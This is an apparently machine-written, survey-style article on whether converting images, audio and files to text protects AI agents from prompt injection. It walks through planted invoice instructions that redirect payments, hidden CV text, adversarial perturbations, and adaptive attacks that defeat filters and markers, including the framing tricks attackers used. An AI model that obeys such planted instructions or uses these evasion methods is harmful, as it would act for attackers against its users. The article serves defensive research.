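# Converting images, audio and files to text as a security boundary for AI agents

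## How agents take in images, sound and files

Converting images, audio and files to text is a proposed safeguard for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software. Agents read a lot of material that strangers have written, photographed or recorded, including web pages, scanned letters, email attachments and voice messages. Anyone who can hide an instruction in that material may be able to make the agent act against its user's interests. With the safeguard, the part of the agent that chooses actions receives only text, or a few values in a fixed format, and never the original picture, recording or file. Security researchers disagree about whether this helps, partly because several quite different kinds of conversion output are called text.

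### Agents and planners

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model with a fixed set of tools, such as functions that search the web or read email. A system prompt gives the model its standing instructions, and the user adds a request and sometimes a document. The model then works in a loop, and at each turn it either calls a tool or writes a message to the user. When it calls a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, which the model uses to choose its next step. The loop ends when the model writes a final message or reaches a turn limit.

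*Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) divides agents that handle pictures or sound as well as words into perception, planning and action, with planning as the core. The planner is the model that decides which actions to take and calls the tools. In many products the same model also handles perception, but a developer can assign perception to a separate component, and the safeguard depends on doing so.

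Suppose an agent pays bills for a small firm and can read the firm's email, look up suppliers and order bank transfers. It receives a scanned invoice for €1,240. Near the bottom edge, in pale grey, is an instruction for AI assistants to change the supplier's bank account. A clerk glancing at the page would probably miss it, but an agent that followed it would send the money to a thief.

### Two routes to the planner

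A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that it represents internally as long lists of numbers. On the native route, a picture becomes lists of numbers of the same sort without ever passing through words. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, set out the usual blueprint. An encoder, which its makers have trained separately on images or sound, turns the input into numerical representations. A connector, often a single linear transformation, maps these into the space the language model uses for text. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, write the whole process for a text $x^T$ and an image $x^I$ as

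$$\theta(x^T, x^I) = \theta_{dec}\big(\theta_{emb}(x^T)\ \|\ \phi_{enc}(x^I)\big)$$

Here $\theta_{emb}$ turns the words into numbers, $\phi_{enc}$ is the image encoder, the double bar joins the two results end to end, and $\theta_{dec}$ is the set of layers that produce the model's output. Those layers process the user's words and the image as one sequence, so either can influence the output.

Models take in a modest amount of data per image. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 converts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patch representations, then averages these down to 256 visual tokens. Anthropic's developer documentation counts one visual token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels. Anthropic calculates that an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch would need 2,145 tokens, more than the standard budget of 1,568, so the system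 first shrinks the page. The invoice would then reach the model as about 1,550 visual tokens.

Some newer models have no separate encoder. Google's Gemma-4 12B projects patches of pixels and 40-millisecond slices of sound straight into the token space. Harwath and colleagues tested whether the model's early layers do the encoder's work instead. They kept a recording fixed, changed the accompanying text and picture, and measured how much the model's internal representation of the sound changed. It hardly changed through the first 12 of 48 layers, with similarity well above 0.9 (1 means no change). So the model still has an encoding stage inside it. With or without a separate encoder, the picture is not turned into words that a developer could read, log or restrict before the planner receives it.

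The other route uses a converter, which is any component that turns an image, recording or file into text or values. Text recognisers, captioners, speech recognisers and document parsers are all converters. The planner can then be a text-only model, but conversion can lose information, and how much depends on the input. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) rates the loss as minimal for audio transcripts but holds that images and video need native processing, because conversion drops spatial and temporal detail.

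Commercial systems often use both routes at once. According to Anthropic's *PDF support* page, the system converts each page of a PDF to an image, extracts its text, and gives the model both. If a safeguard cleaned only the extracted text of a PDF invoice, the planner would still receive the unchanged image.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The grey line on the invoice is a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker plants in content an agent reads so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* stresses that the instruction comes from a third party, neither the user nor the AI. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from recruitment. An employer asks a model to score CVs, and one applicant's CV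 contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate for interview.

The title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent this attack completely because a database engine can keep commands separate from data. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it, without separating the two. For that reason, David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

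A jailbreak is an attempt, usually by the user, to make a model produce content it should refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which defeat the model designer's intent, from prompt injections, which defeat the user's. People confuse the two often enough that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) published a post to say they are different.

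A defence against jailbreaks may do nothing against prompt injection, and vice versa. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is little help with the invoice, because a bank transfer is an ordinary action and making transfers is this agent's job. Zhang and colleagues treat refusing harmful content and following instructions as separate behaviours, both weaker when the words are in an image. Weaker refusal helps a jailbreaker, since a request that a model refuses as text often succeeds as an image, but weaker instruction-following hinders someone planting commands. The difference in how readily a model obeys the same instruction as text, as an image or as sound is called the modality gap. Good results against jailbreaks are therefore weak evidence about prompt injection, and for images they may even be misleading.

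### What makes something a boundary

A security boundary is a point in a system beyond which the design limits an attacker's influence, whatever the attacker sends. Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows define a boundary as a logical separation between domains with different levels of trust. The classic example is the separation between the kernel and ordinary programs. Microsoft intends to fix serious vulnerabilities that let an attacker cross a boundary. It lists "defense-in-depth" features separately, because they make attacks harder but have known limits, and by default it does not release security updates for ways to bypass them.

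Microsoft (2025) makes a similar distinction for language models between probabilistic defences, which lower the likelihood of an attack, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail even though the model is unpredictable. Software that scans incoming invoices for suspicious phrases is probabilistic. A payment tool that rejects any account missing from the firm's supplier records is deterministic, provided the planner cannot edit those records. With this check in place, the grey line cannot redirect the money to an unlisted account, however it is worded. The guarantee doesn't depend on the planner's judgement, but it covers only the account and not the amount.

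Filters have a comparatively poor record. David C argues that blocking known phrases fails because an attacker can reword them in endless ways. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that well-developed attacks now resemble ordinary business correspondence, so detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The company recommends limiting what a manipulated agent can do.

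The usual measure of all these defences is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed or tuned against the defence under test. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but under adaptive attack the rate rose above 90% for most of the 12. The 12 included Spotlighting, which marks the untrusted text in a prompt, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after that text. Success rates against these two were as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks, but exceeded 95% for both when an automated search kept revising the attack's wording.

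Willison (2025) writes in *Prompt injection* that "99% is a failing grade" in application security, because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. By that standard, a low attack success rate can't establish that conversion to text is a security boundary. Establishing that requires showing what an attacker can get through the converter and what the planner could be led to do with it.

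### Instructions with and without words

Attackers have at least three ways to hide an instruction in a picture, recording or file. The simplest is to use words that a person could see or hear but overlooks, like the grey line on the invoice. Current models readily act on such words. Zhang and colleagues gave six models a single harmless instruction, as text or as a picture of text, and all six complied with both forms almost every time.

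Other text is invisible to people but easy for software to read. Microsoft mentions white text on a white background and non-printing Unicode characters, which take up no visible space on the page. The CV in the recruitment example also contains hidden text, so a human reviewer could read it closely and find nothing wrong.

An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an image or sound that contains no words and that people barely notice, but that alters how a model interprets the input. Work on using perturbations to plant instructions in images and sounds began with Bagdasaryan and colleagues in 2023. They first tried adding written words to a picture or a spoken command to a recording, but this did not work on LLaVA and PandaGPT, the two open models they were attacking. With full access to a model's internals, they then used optimisation to search for a change that would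 make the model reply with text they had chosen when a user asked about the image or recording.

In one demonstration, a doctored sound clip made PandaGPT output a phishing message. In others, the doctored input made the model reply with an instruction. Chatbots keep their earlier replies in the conversation, so the model continued to follow that instruction in later answers. In this way, one picture made LLaVA talk like a pirate. The doctored inputs retained enough of their content for the models to discuss them sensibly.

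These were proofs of concept, with a handful of examples on simple models. The researchers put no limit on the size of the changes, some of which looked like image-processing faults, and in the pirate type of attack the user could read the planted instruction in the model's first reply. Later work addressed some of these limitations. Wang and colleagues kept the change to the image within a fixed bound and attacked agents whose internals they could not inspect. They tuned the image on publicly available encoders and relied on the effect carrying over to the agents. They reported attack success rates at least 26.4% above those of earlier methods, but they also planted instructions in the agent's text inputs, so the image accounts for only part of that result. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) has since applied audio injections to multimodal agents.

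A first attempt in 2023 to attack LLaVA and PandaGPT through writing in pictures failed because the models did not act on it. Attacking them therefore took computation and access to the model. Today's models read such writing very well, so an attacker often needs only a word processor.

### What a converter can write

OpenAI's developer documentation suggests using vision models to read visible text in an image, describe the image, or answer questions about it. Converter output falls into roughly the same three types. A verbatim transcript repeats the words in the input. A free description describes or summarises the input in unrestricted prose. A fixed-format answer can only be a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list the developer set in advance.

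| How the invoice arrives | What the planner receives |
|---|---|
| Native encoding | About 1,550 visual tokens represent the whole page, grey line included. |
| Verbatim transcript | The amount, the due date and the instruction to change the bank account all arrive as ordinary text, with nothing left to show that one line was faint. |
| Free description | A sentence or two of the converter's own prose gives the amount and date, and may omit the grey line, mention it, or restate it as a fact ("the supplier has a new account"). |
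| Fixed-format answer | Two values arrive, 1240.00 and 15 January, and nothing else. |

An accurate verbatim transcript copies whatever is on the page, so an attacker can write part of the planner's input directly. A free description removes that direct control, but the format doesn't restrict its length or wording, so it can still contain an instruction.

A fixed output format limits how much information the converter can pass to the agent. The converter in such designs is often a quarantined model, which reads untrusted content but cannot call tools. The limit can be calculated. A yes or no conveys at most one bit, and a choice from a list of $n$ items at most $\log_2 n$ bits, or three bits for a list of eight. An amount below €100,000, in whole cents, has ten million possible values, or about 23 bits. None of these values is a sentence, so an instruction hidden in an invoice as grey text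 cannot reach the agent, even if it completely takes over the converter. It could still make the converter report €12,400 when the invoice is for €1,240.

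## The case for turning everything into text first

The broadest version of the safeguard turns every picture, recording and file into text, as a verbatim transcript or a free description, and gives the planner only that text. Supporters argue that a hostile caption, even if it can still do harm, is easier to handle than a hostile picture, because developers have better tools for text, models have had more safety training on text, and an attacker has far less room in a caption than in an image.

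### Tools and training

Once the invoice is text, a program can search it for account numbers, run it through an injection filter, mark it as coming from a stranger and log it so that an auditor can search it a year later. These steps are much harder when the invoice is represented as 1,550 visual tokens.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can filter out prompt injections in text and in screenshots. The researchers collected 38,675 web pages containing injections, most of them found on live websites, and paired each with a copy without the injection. They converted every page into three text formats and a screenshot, then asked models to identify the attacks. They scored the models using F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and has a maximum of 100. GPT-5.4 nano scored 78.4 on its best text format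 and 37.5 on screenshots. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 73.9 to 64.8, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost less than five points. But a small detector that the researchers trained on screenshots scored 93.3, about the same as their text detector on two of its three formats. The advantage of text may therefore come mostly from what models were trained on, and further training can remove it.

The claim about safety training goes back to experiments on small models. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024), Gou, Chen and colleagues put 1,110 harmful questions to five models, each with a harmless, irrelevant picture. All five models almost always responded harmlessly without the picture, but four of them did so only about a fifth of the time with it. *DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) presents a defence based on the same premise, which transcribes images so that the model reasons mainly in text, "where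 safety controls are more reliable".

Newer models may no longer have this weakness. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, disguised harmful requests as mathematics and sent them either as text or as a picture of the same text. The requests succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 54% of the time as text and 34% as pictures. Developers may have since closed the image loophole, though the study did not test this explanation. Text could therefore be less safe than images for some current models, at least when requests are disguised.

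### How much a caption can carry

The argument about capacity is the easiest to quantify. A message with $n$ positions and $k$ choices at each can carry at most $n \log_2 k$ bits.

| Carrier | Choices | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Colour image, 1024 by 1024 pixels | 3,145,728 colour values, 256 levels each | about 25,000,000 bits |
| The same image, with each value moved by at most one level | 3 for each value | about 5,000,000 bits |
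| Caption of 500 characters | 95 printable characters at each position | about 3,300 bits |
| Command of 60 characters | 95 printable characters at each position | about 400 bits |

The image holds more than 7,000 times as much data as the caption. Changes far too small to see still give an attacker about five million bits to work with, and adversarial perturbations depend on that freedom. Pixel values also vary almost smoothly, so an optimiser can improve an attack in many tiny steps. Words are harder to search this way because a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect on a model's behaviour. Nasr and colleagues think gradient-based attacks on text are still unreliable, and note that one well-known method needs 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a 20-token suffix.

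Conversion keeps an image's pixels from the planner, although an attacker can still aim a perturbation at the converter. Conversion can't keep commands out of the text, however. A 500-character caption has room for eight 60-character commands, and an attacker needs only one. A limit short enough to exclude commands of that length would also exclude most useful descriptions, and a shorter command might still fit.

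Information theory suggests another way to look at this. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, borrow the Shannon–Hartley formula for the capacity of a noisy channel,

$$C = B \log_2(1 + S/N)$$

where $B$ is bandwidth, $S$ is signal and $N$ is noise. They use it as an analogy for how information moves through a multimodal system, and place defences that clean up a model's input inside the logarithm, where returns diminish. Raising $S/N$ from 15 to 31, for example, only takes the logarithm from 4 to 5. Bandwidth sits outside, so halving it halves the capacity. But by bandwidth they mean the range of actions the system still permits after its restrictions apply. A caption limit restricts what flows from the converter to the planner and leaves that range alone. If the bill-paying agent could pay any account before, it still can.

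### ECSO and the decoy images

Gou and colleagues turned their finding about pictures and refusals into a defence called ECSO, short for the paper's title. It needs no training and uses one model $F$ for everything. Given an image $v$ and a question $x$, it works as follows:

1. The model answers normally, with the image in view: $\tilde{y} = F(v, x)$.
2. The model judges whether its own answer is harmful: $s = F(v, P_{det}(x, \tilde{y}))$, where $P_{det}$ is a prompt asking for a yes or no. If the answer passes, the user receives it and the procedure ends.
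3. If the answer fails, the model describes the image with the question in mind: $c = F(v, P_{trans}(x))$.
4. The model answers again from the caption alone: $y = F(\text{null}, P_{gen}(c, x))$. The prompt $P_{gen}$ also asks for a harmless and ethical answer.

Gou and colleagues tested this method on a benchmark in which most of the harmful content is in the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless responses rose from 48.1% to 90.3% when the pictures showed typed words, from 85.0% to 95.4% when they showed a generated scene, and from 48.8% to 86.4% when they combined the two. The five models tested misjudged between 0% and 4.6% of harmless queries as harmful, so ordinary use suffered little.

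Captioning doesn't account for all of this improvement. When the same model received the harmful questions as plain text, 81.9% of its responses were harmless, which is below all three ECSO results. Gou and colleagues attribute the difference to ECSO's last step, which asks for a harmless and ethical answer. When they kept the image alongside the caption, 85.6% of responses to the 1,110 questions with irrelevant pictures were harmless, against 91.8% with the image removed. Removing the image therefore contributed only about six points of ECSO's 71.3-point gain on that set. It mattered more on the benchmark with harmful pictures.

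The decoy-image study, from August 2026, raises a similar doubt. Zhang, Guan and colleagues disguised harmful requests as code-completion exercises or logic problems and sent them to five commercial models. Without an image, ECSO had almost no effect. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the code-style attack succeeded 83% of the time with or without ECSO. When they attached an unrelated image of a typed line about a mountain landscape, the success rate with ECSO fell to 10%. With ECSO, adding the image lowered the rate by at least 20 points in eight of the ten combinations of model and disguise. A blank white image worked about as well. Without ECSO, the image made little difference.

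An empty image has no hidden content for a caption to expose. The researchers hypothesize that any image triggers ECSO's extra round of checking and that this checking causes the effect, but they could not inspect the commercial systems to confirm it. The effect also appeared on three open models that run without a vendor's moderation, though it was weak on one of them.

As a defence, attaching a decoy image to every request raised the models' refusal rate on harmless requests from 3–22% to 20–79%. Attaching the image only when a detector spotted a disguised request avoided nearly all of the extra refusals, but the detector caught only 12–16% of logic attacks, compared with almost every code-style attack. The attacks it missed succeeded about as often as before.

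### From jailbreaks to prompt injection

Both experiments concern jailbreaks, and their results may not carry over to prompt injection. If ECSO were used on the invoice, the model would first read the image directly, including the grey line, and could order the transfer immediately. Even if the developer held back every tool call until the self-check was over, the transfer would probably go ahead without the image being converted to text, because the check asks whether the response is harmful, unsafe or unethical, and paying a supplier is none of these.

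Converting every image up front avoids that, but the captions create a new problem. In the examples Gou and colleagues print, the captions quote the words written in the picture. This helps against a jailbreak, because the model recognises the harmful phrase once it is text and refuses. In a prompt injection, an equally accurate caption gives the planner the attacker's instruction in clean text. Zhang and colleagues think models learn to obey instructions almost entirely through text, which is why their defence converts in the opposite direction. The premise about safety training therefore doesn't apply to prompt injection, and it may even count against conversion. The premises about tools and room still hold, since they don't depend on what the attacker wants.

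In one test in the decoy study, which comes close to prompt injection, the attacker chose the image so that its caption would contain an instruction not to refuse. On GPT-4o mini, the success rate of the code-style attack rose from 6% to 24%, still far below the 78% without any defence. Most of the successes were code skeletons that did nothing harmful, so the true success rate is lower. The test covered 50 prompts on one model.

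*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection, using images tuned to hijack vision-language models. One defence extracts the text from the image, removes anything that looks like an injection, and gives the model the cleaned text along with the original picture. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 47%, 47% and 85% of the time in three tests. The cleaned text lowered these rates to 38%, 19% and 46%, and adding a warning to ignore instructions found only in the image lowered them further, to 32%, 3% and 16%. Cleaned text evidently helps, but attacks can still succeed when the model also sees the picture, and these attackers had not adapted to the defences. The experiment did not test removing the picture, as a text-first design would.

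### Media conversion in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is software for running a personal agent that people can message through chat apps such as Telegram. According to its documentation page *Media understanding*, OpenClaw can summarise incoming images, audio and video before the agent replies. The stated reason is that short text makes it easier to handle commands and route messages than raw files do, so it would be unfair to judge the feature as a failed security boundary. It still shows how ordinary engineering choices affect a plan to convert everything to text.

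OpenClaw limits descriptions of images and videos to 500 characters by default but sets no default limit on audio transcripts. It processes only the first attachment of each kind. If the agent's main model can read images, OpenClaw normally skips the description and passes the image directly to that model. An operator can override this by naming a separate model for images, and the agent then receives only text for each image that the separate model describes successfully.

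Images that OpenClaw did not select for conversion, or that the converter failed on, can still go to the main model as images. Conversion errors do not block a reply, and turning off image description does not stop the main model from receiving images directly. If someone sends the bill-paying agent two scans and the second has the grey line, the agent may well get a text summary of the first and the full image of the second.

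A system fails open if it lets material through when a check breaks down, and fails closed if it holds the material back. Failing open is reasonable for a chat assistant, because users would rather have an answer than an error message. A security boundary has to fail closed, since otherwise an attacker can simply make the converter fail, which is usually much easier than getting an instruction through it. An oversized or damaged file may be enough. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies principles from 1970s computer security to agents, including safe defaults and a check on every access. ECSO fails open in its second step, where wrongly judging an answer safe ends the procedure with the image still in use.

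OpenClaw comes closer to failing closed with documents. If it can't read one, it sends the agent a short note saying so. The bill-paying agent could do the same with images and pass the unreadable ones to a clerk. This would cause delays, and a nuisance sender could create work by sending bad scans, but nobody would lose money because of an image that the converter never processed.

Converting voice messages to text creates a further problem, because words that had no effect as sound can become commands. OpenClaw's *Audio and voice notes* explains that a successful transcript also becomes the message's command text, so users can speak slash commands, which control the software directly. In groups where the agent answers only when mentioned, a spoken mention counts. OpenClaw separately controls who may message the agent, and a user speaking their own commands is no threat. A forwarded recording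 is more of a problem, because the speaker may not be the person the software trusts.

### Filtering, marking, cutting and rewording

Supporters of text can fairly reply that conversion is only the first half of their proposal, and that the tools come afterwards. Some of these tools work as intended. For example, some self-hosted models treat certain strings of characters as the start of a new speaker's turn, so an attacker can put one in a document to forge a message from the system or the assistant. According to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* page, the software strips the common ones from outside content, which a program can do reliably because the strings are known in advance. OpenClaw also puts markers around text from documents to show that it is untrusted.

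Markers work only if the model treats the marked text as data rather than instructions. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching with automated attacks and a contest with over 500 human participants, who produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching. A common trick was to present the malicious task as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't prevent this, because the agent treats the malicious task as part of that request.

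Judging by the bit counts, cutting the text short offers limited protection. Rewording looks more promising against attacks that depend on an exact string of odd tokens, because a paraphrase would probably break the string. But a faithful paraphrase of "update the supplier's account before paying" still contains the same instruction. The model doing the rewording also has to read the attacker's text, and may obey it.

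Filters are the remaining defense. Nasr and colleagues attacked four of them with a search program that received each filter's verdict and confidence score as feedback. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts read like routine office procedure, such as a company policy that every calendar change requires deleting a tracking file. A filter that flagged such sentences would also flag a lot of legitimate email. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer, because they are easy to deploy and stop careless attackers.

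Filters have improved since, mainly on false alarms. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of any general model, about 91, but flagged 14–15% of harmless web pages. Their small trained detector flagged 1.4–7.4%, depending on the text format, and had an F1 of 93 to 98. If the filters flagged invoices at the same rates, a firm that receives 1,000 harmless invoices a month would have to check about 140 to 150 by hand with GPT-6 Astra, or 14 to 74 with the trained detector.

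The choice of text format affects which attacks a filter catches. Chen and colleagues made sure that the injection survived in every version of a page, yet an open model, GPT-OSS 20B, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single format and 87.7% when an alarm in any of the three formats counted as a detection. A developer who converts a file to text in several ways and filters each version would catch more attacks, but presumably also get more false alarms.

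Chen and colleagues also ran fifteen models as agents on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page as an attack when asked separately. This is a good reason to put a dedicated filter in front of the planner, because a model apparently doesn't use its ability to detect attacks while performing a task.

The main difficulty is still that attackers can keep trying, for example by emailing a firm a hundred invoices. Injections copied word for word from the benchmark succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against seven agents. When attackers had up to 64 attempts per task and revised the injections based on how the agent reacted, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79–95% against the others. Attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, succeeded less often, at 8% for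 Sonnet 5 and 29% for GPT-5.5. These figures are for agents without the trained detector in front of them. Narisetty and colleagues cite a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where the success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

Checks on what leaves the model have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attackers trying to extract protected information from chatbots over 500 rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after about 250 rounds, while a filter on the output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which applies fixed rules to an agent's tool calls, and found that it cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote by hand to get around it succeeded 2.6%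 of the time, though they used one small model and a single attack template. Both checks apply to what the model produces, whatever the format of the input, so an agent that reads images natively could use them just as well.

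## The case for keeping untrusted content out of text

Filters, markers and logs all need text, but language models have also learned to follow instructions in text. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend converting untrusted text into an image before it reaches the planner. If they are right about why this works, a text recogniser that turns the grey line on the invoice into clean text may help the attacker.

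Zhang and colleagues base their argument on how models are trained. A model first learns to write fluently from large amounts of text, and developers then teach it to follow instructions using written requests paired with good responses. In training, models mostly learn to describe pictures or answer questions about them, and to transcribe recordings. The researchers therefore expected models to act on a typed command much more readily than on the same command in a picture or recording, even when the models can read or hear it clearly.

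### Two instructions at once

Models follow an instruction in an image almost every time if it is the only instruction they get. To test which form models follow when typed and image instructions conflict, Zhang and colleagues gave six models 21 pairs of incompatible instructions, with one instruction typed and the other in an image. In one pair, the requested replies were "HELLO" and "GOODBYE". Others contrasted a sentence about a cat with one about a dog, or French with German. The researchers varied which instruction was in the image and which came first, and ran each pair five times in each of the four arrangements, for 420 queries per model.

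Every model followed the typed instruction more often than the one in the image. The ratio was about 2 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 300 to 1 for Kimi-K2.6. This test alone can't show whether the models favour text itself or whatever looks like the user's own message, since people normally type their requests. The attack experiments separate the two better because they put the untrusted content in the same place in the conversation whether it is text or an image.

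Some researchers use "modality gap" for a different effect, and a model can have either gap without the other. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) applies the term to models doing worse at mathematics, coding and knowledge questions when the questions are presented as images, mainly because the models skip their step-by-step reasoning.

### Pictionary, DirectInject and AgentDojo

The defence, called Pictionary, converts untrusted text into an image of black letters on a white background and gives the model only the image. The system prompt, the user's request and the tool descriptions stay as text. An agent's software usually can't tell which tool results an attacker has influenced, so Pictionary converts all of them, without filtering or rewording any. If an attacker adds a fake marker for the end of the untrusted content, the marker becomes part of the image too.

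Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on two benchmarks. They built DirectInject to test documents that a user gives to the model. It pairs each of four documents (an article, some code, a CV and an email) with each of 14 planted goals, such as transferring money or deleting a file, for 56 combinations. The user asks for a summary and answers to three factual questions, none of which requires a tool. The attack succeeds if the model calls the attacker's chosen tool, even with the wrong details.

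*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that come across planted instructions while working in four simulated workplaces: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 combinations of a user task with an attacker's goal. Version 1.2.1, which the Pictionary tests used, has 949 combinations, according to *SecOPD* (2026). Ordinary code checks the final state of the simulated accounts to decide whether the user and the attacker achieved their goals. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection might hijack it too.

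In one of the banking tasks, the agent has to pay a bill contained in a file. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the planted text replaces the payment details, so no agent could pay the bill correctly. Such flaws distort the scores for useful work under attack more than they distort the attack success rate.

### How much Pictionary reduces attacks

Against seven fixed attack wordings, Pictionary lowered the attack success rate in almost every case and never raised it. On DirectInject, the rate for GPT-5.4 mini fell from 75% to zero. Some models still followed many of the attack instructions shown as pictures. The rate fell from 83.1% to 41.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on AgentDojo, and from 100% to 64.3% for Grok 4.3 on DirectInject.

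Zhang and colleagues then let attackers adapt. One automated attacker used reinforcement learning to find short endings that made an injection more effective. Another, an AI agent, wrote whole injections and revised them after reading the victim's responses. Seven human experts also spent 144 hours devising attacks and submitted 2,894 strategies, of which 386 worked against at least one model as text or as an image. The researchers pooled what all the attackers had found and replayed it against six models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They counted a combination of user task and attacker's goal as broken if any attack in the pool worked.

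| Model | Attack success as text | Attack success as image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The impressive 97.6% result for Claude Haiku 4.5 comes from an unusually compliant version of the model. With its default prompt, the model often put off vague financial requests, and no attacks succeeded in the reported trials. The researchers added a prompt telling it that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. For Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the drop was about one case each, because those models already ignored most planted text and Pictionary had little room to help. It barely helped Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

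Pictionary did better than three defences that work on text. Attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time with Pictionary on each of three models, and between 12.5% and 32.1% of the time with the best of the other defences, which rewrites documents to remove injections. The comparison used only three attack wordings, none of them tuned to a particular defence.

Some attacks still succeed, so Pictionary is a probabilistic defence and not a security boundary. Zhang and colleagues present it as an addition to other defences.

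### The same effect with sound

If models follow commands in text because of their training, a planted command should be less effective in any other format. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having a speech synthesiser read the DirectInject documents aloud and giving the recordings, without transcripts, to two audio models. With text, 27.3% of attacks succeeded on GPT-Audio mini and 50.5% on Qwen3.5 Omni-Plus. With audio, the rates fell to 1.3% and 15.8%. The models could still answer questions from the recordings, completing 91.3% and 93.4% of the user's tasks under attack.

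The researchers call this a proof of concept. It used only fixed attack wordings, with no attacks tuned to the audio. Still, it suggests that the protection comes from keeping untrusted content out of text, rather than from anything specific to images.

### Misread digits and broken code

Agents lose some accuracy when they read everything from pictures. On $\tau^2$-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, Pictionary lowered task success by only 0.9 to 2.1 points. On SWE-bench Verified, where an agent repairs real software, Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%. To edit a file, the agent has to quote exactly the line it is changing, and one misread character makes the edit fail. For Haiku 4.5, the share of edits that failed because the quoted text wasn't in the file rose from 0.8% to 37.4%. The agent could try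 again, so most of these failures didn't make the whole task fail. Pictionary also raised the cost of running the models by 26% to 55% per task.

Misreadings also matter for the bill-paying agent. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to transcribe images of text, Haiku 4.5 got 99.4% of all words right but only 92.7% of those containing digits, @ signs or web links. It tended to add or drop zeros in long account numbers.

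An attack can also fail because the model misreads one of the attacker's details, such as an account number. To test whether this alone explains why Pictionary works, the researchers rescored the fixed attacks on AgentDojo, counting every attempt at the harmful action as a success even if the details were wrong. Attack success rates for images rose by at most 6.2 points, and images still protected most models much better than text did, so misreading explains only a small part of the effect.

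### A gap that training can close

In a comparison of four open base models with their instruction-trained versions, instruction training widened the gap between the success rates of text and image attacks. In Qwen3.5-9B, it raised attack success on DirectInject from 2.4% to 69.0% with text, but only from zero to 4.8% with images. The other three pairs changed in the same direction. Instruction training can't be the gap's only source, though, because text attacks already succeeded 50% of the time against the largest base model, InternVL3.5-38B, compared with 2.4% for image attacks.

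Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove the gap. They drew about 12,000 harmless instructions as images and trained three open models to carry them out. The training data contained no attacks, but the success rate of attacks in images rose by 13 to 19 points on all three models. They didn't train a comparison group on the same instructions as text, so some of the rise could come from the models becoming more obedient in general.

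Developers have good commercial reasons to do something similar, because they want agents that can operate a computer from screenshots and models that reason as well about a photographed question as a typed one. To address weak reasoning on image inputs, *Reading, Not Thinking* proposes training models on written reasoning paired with those inputs. Whether this also makes models more likely to follow instructions in images is untested, so a firm relying on Pictionary would have to rerun its tests each time its supplier updated the model.

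### Testing a transcript directly

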